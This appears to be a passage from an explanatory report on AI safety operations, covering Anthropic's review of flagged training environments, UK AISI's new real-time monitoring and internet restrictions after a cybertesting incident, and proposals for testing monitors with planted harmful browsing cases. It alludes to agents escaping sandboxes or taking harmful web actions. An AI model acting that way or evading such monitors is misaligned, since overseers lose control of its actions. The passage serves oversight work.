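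More flags also mean more work for human reviewers, and Anthropic has had trouble with this review. Reviewers of its training environments sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

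AISI is also adding real-time monitoring and finer controls on what its agents can reach. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and staff now have to justify granting it.

Anthropic went further in October and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes its condition for restoring access: confirmation that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Testing that will be harder than testing for a sandbox escape, because filling in a web form is usually harmless and the monitor has to recognise the few harmful cases. Anthropic could plant harmful cases among ordinary browsing tasks on copies of real websites, then measure how many the monitor catches and how often it interrupts an agent that is doing nothing wrong.
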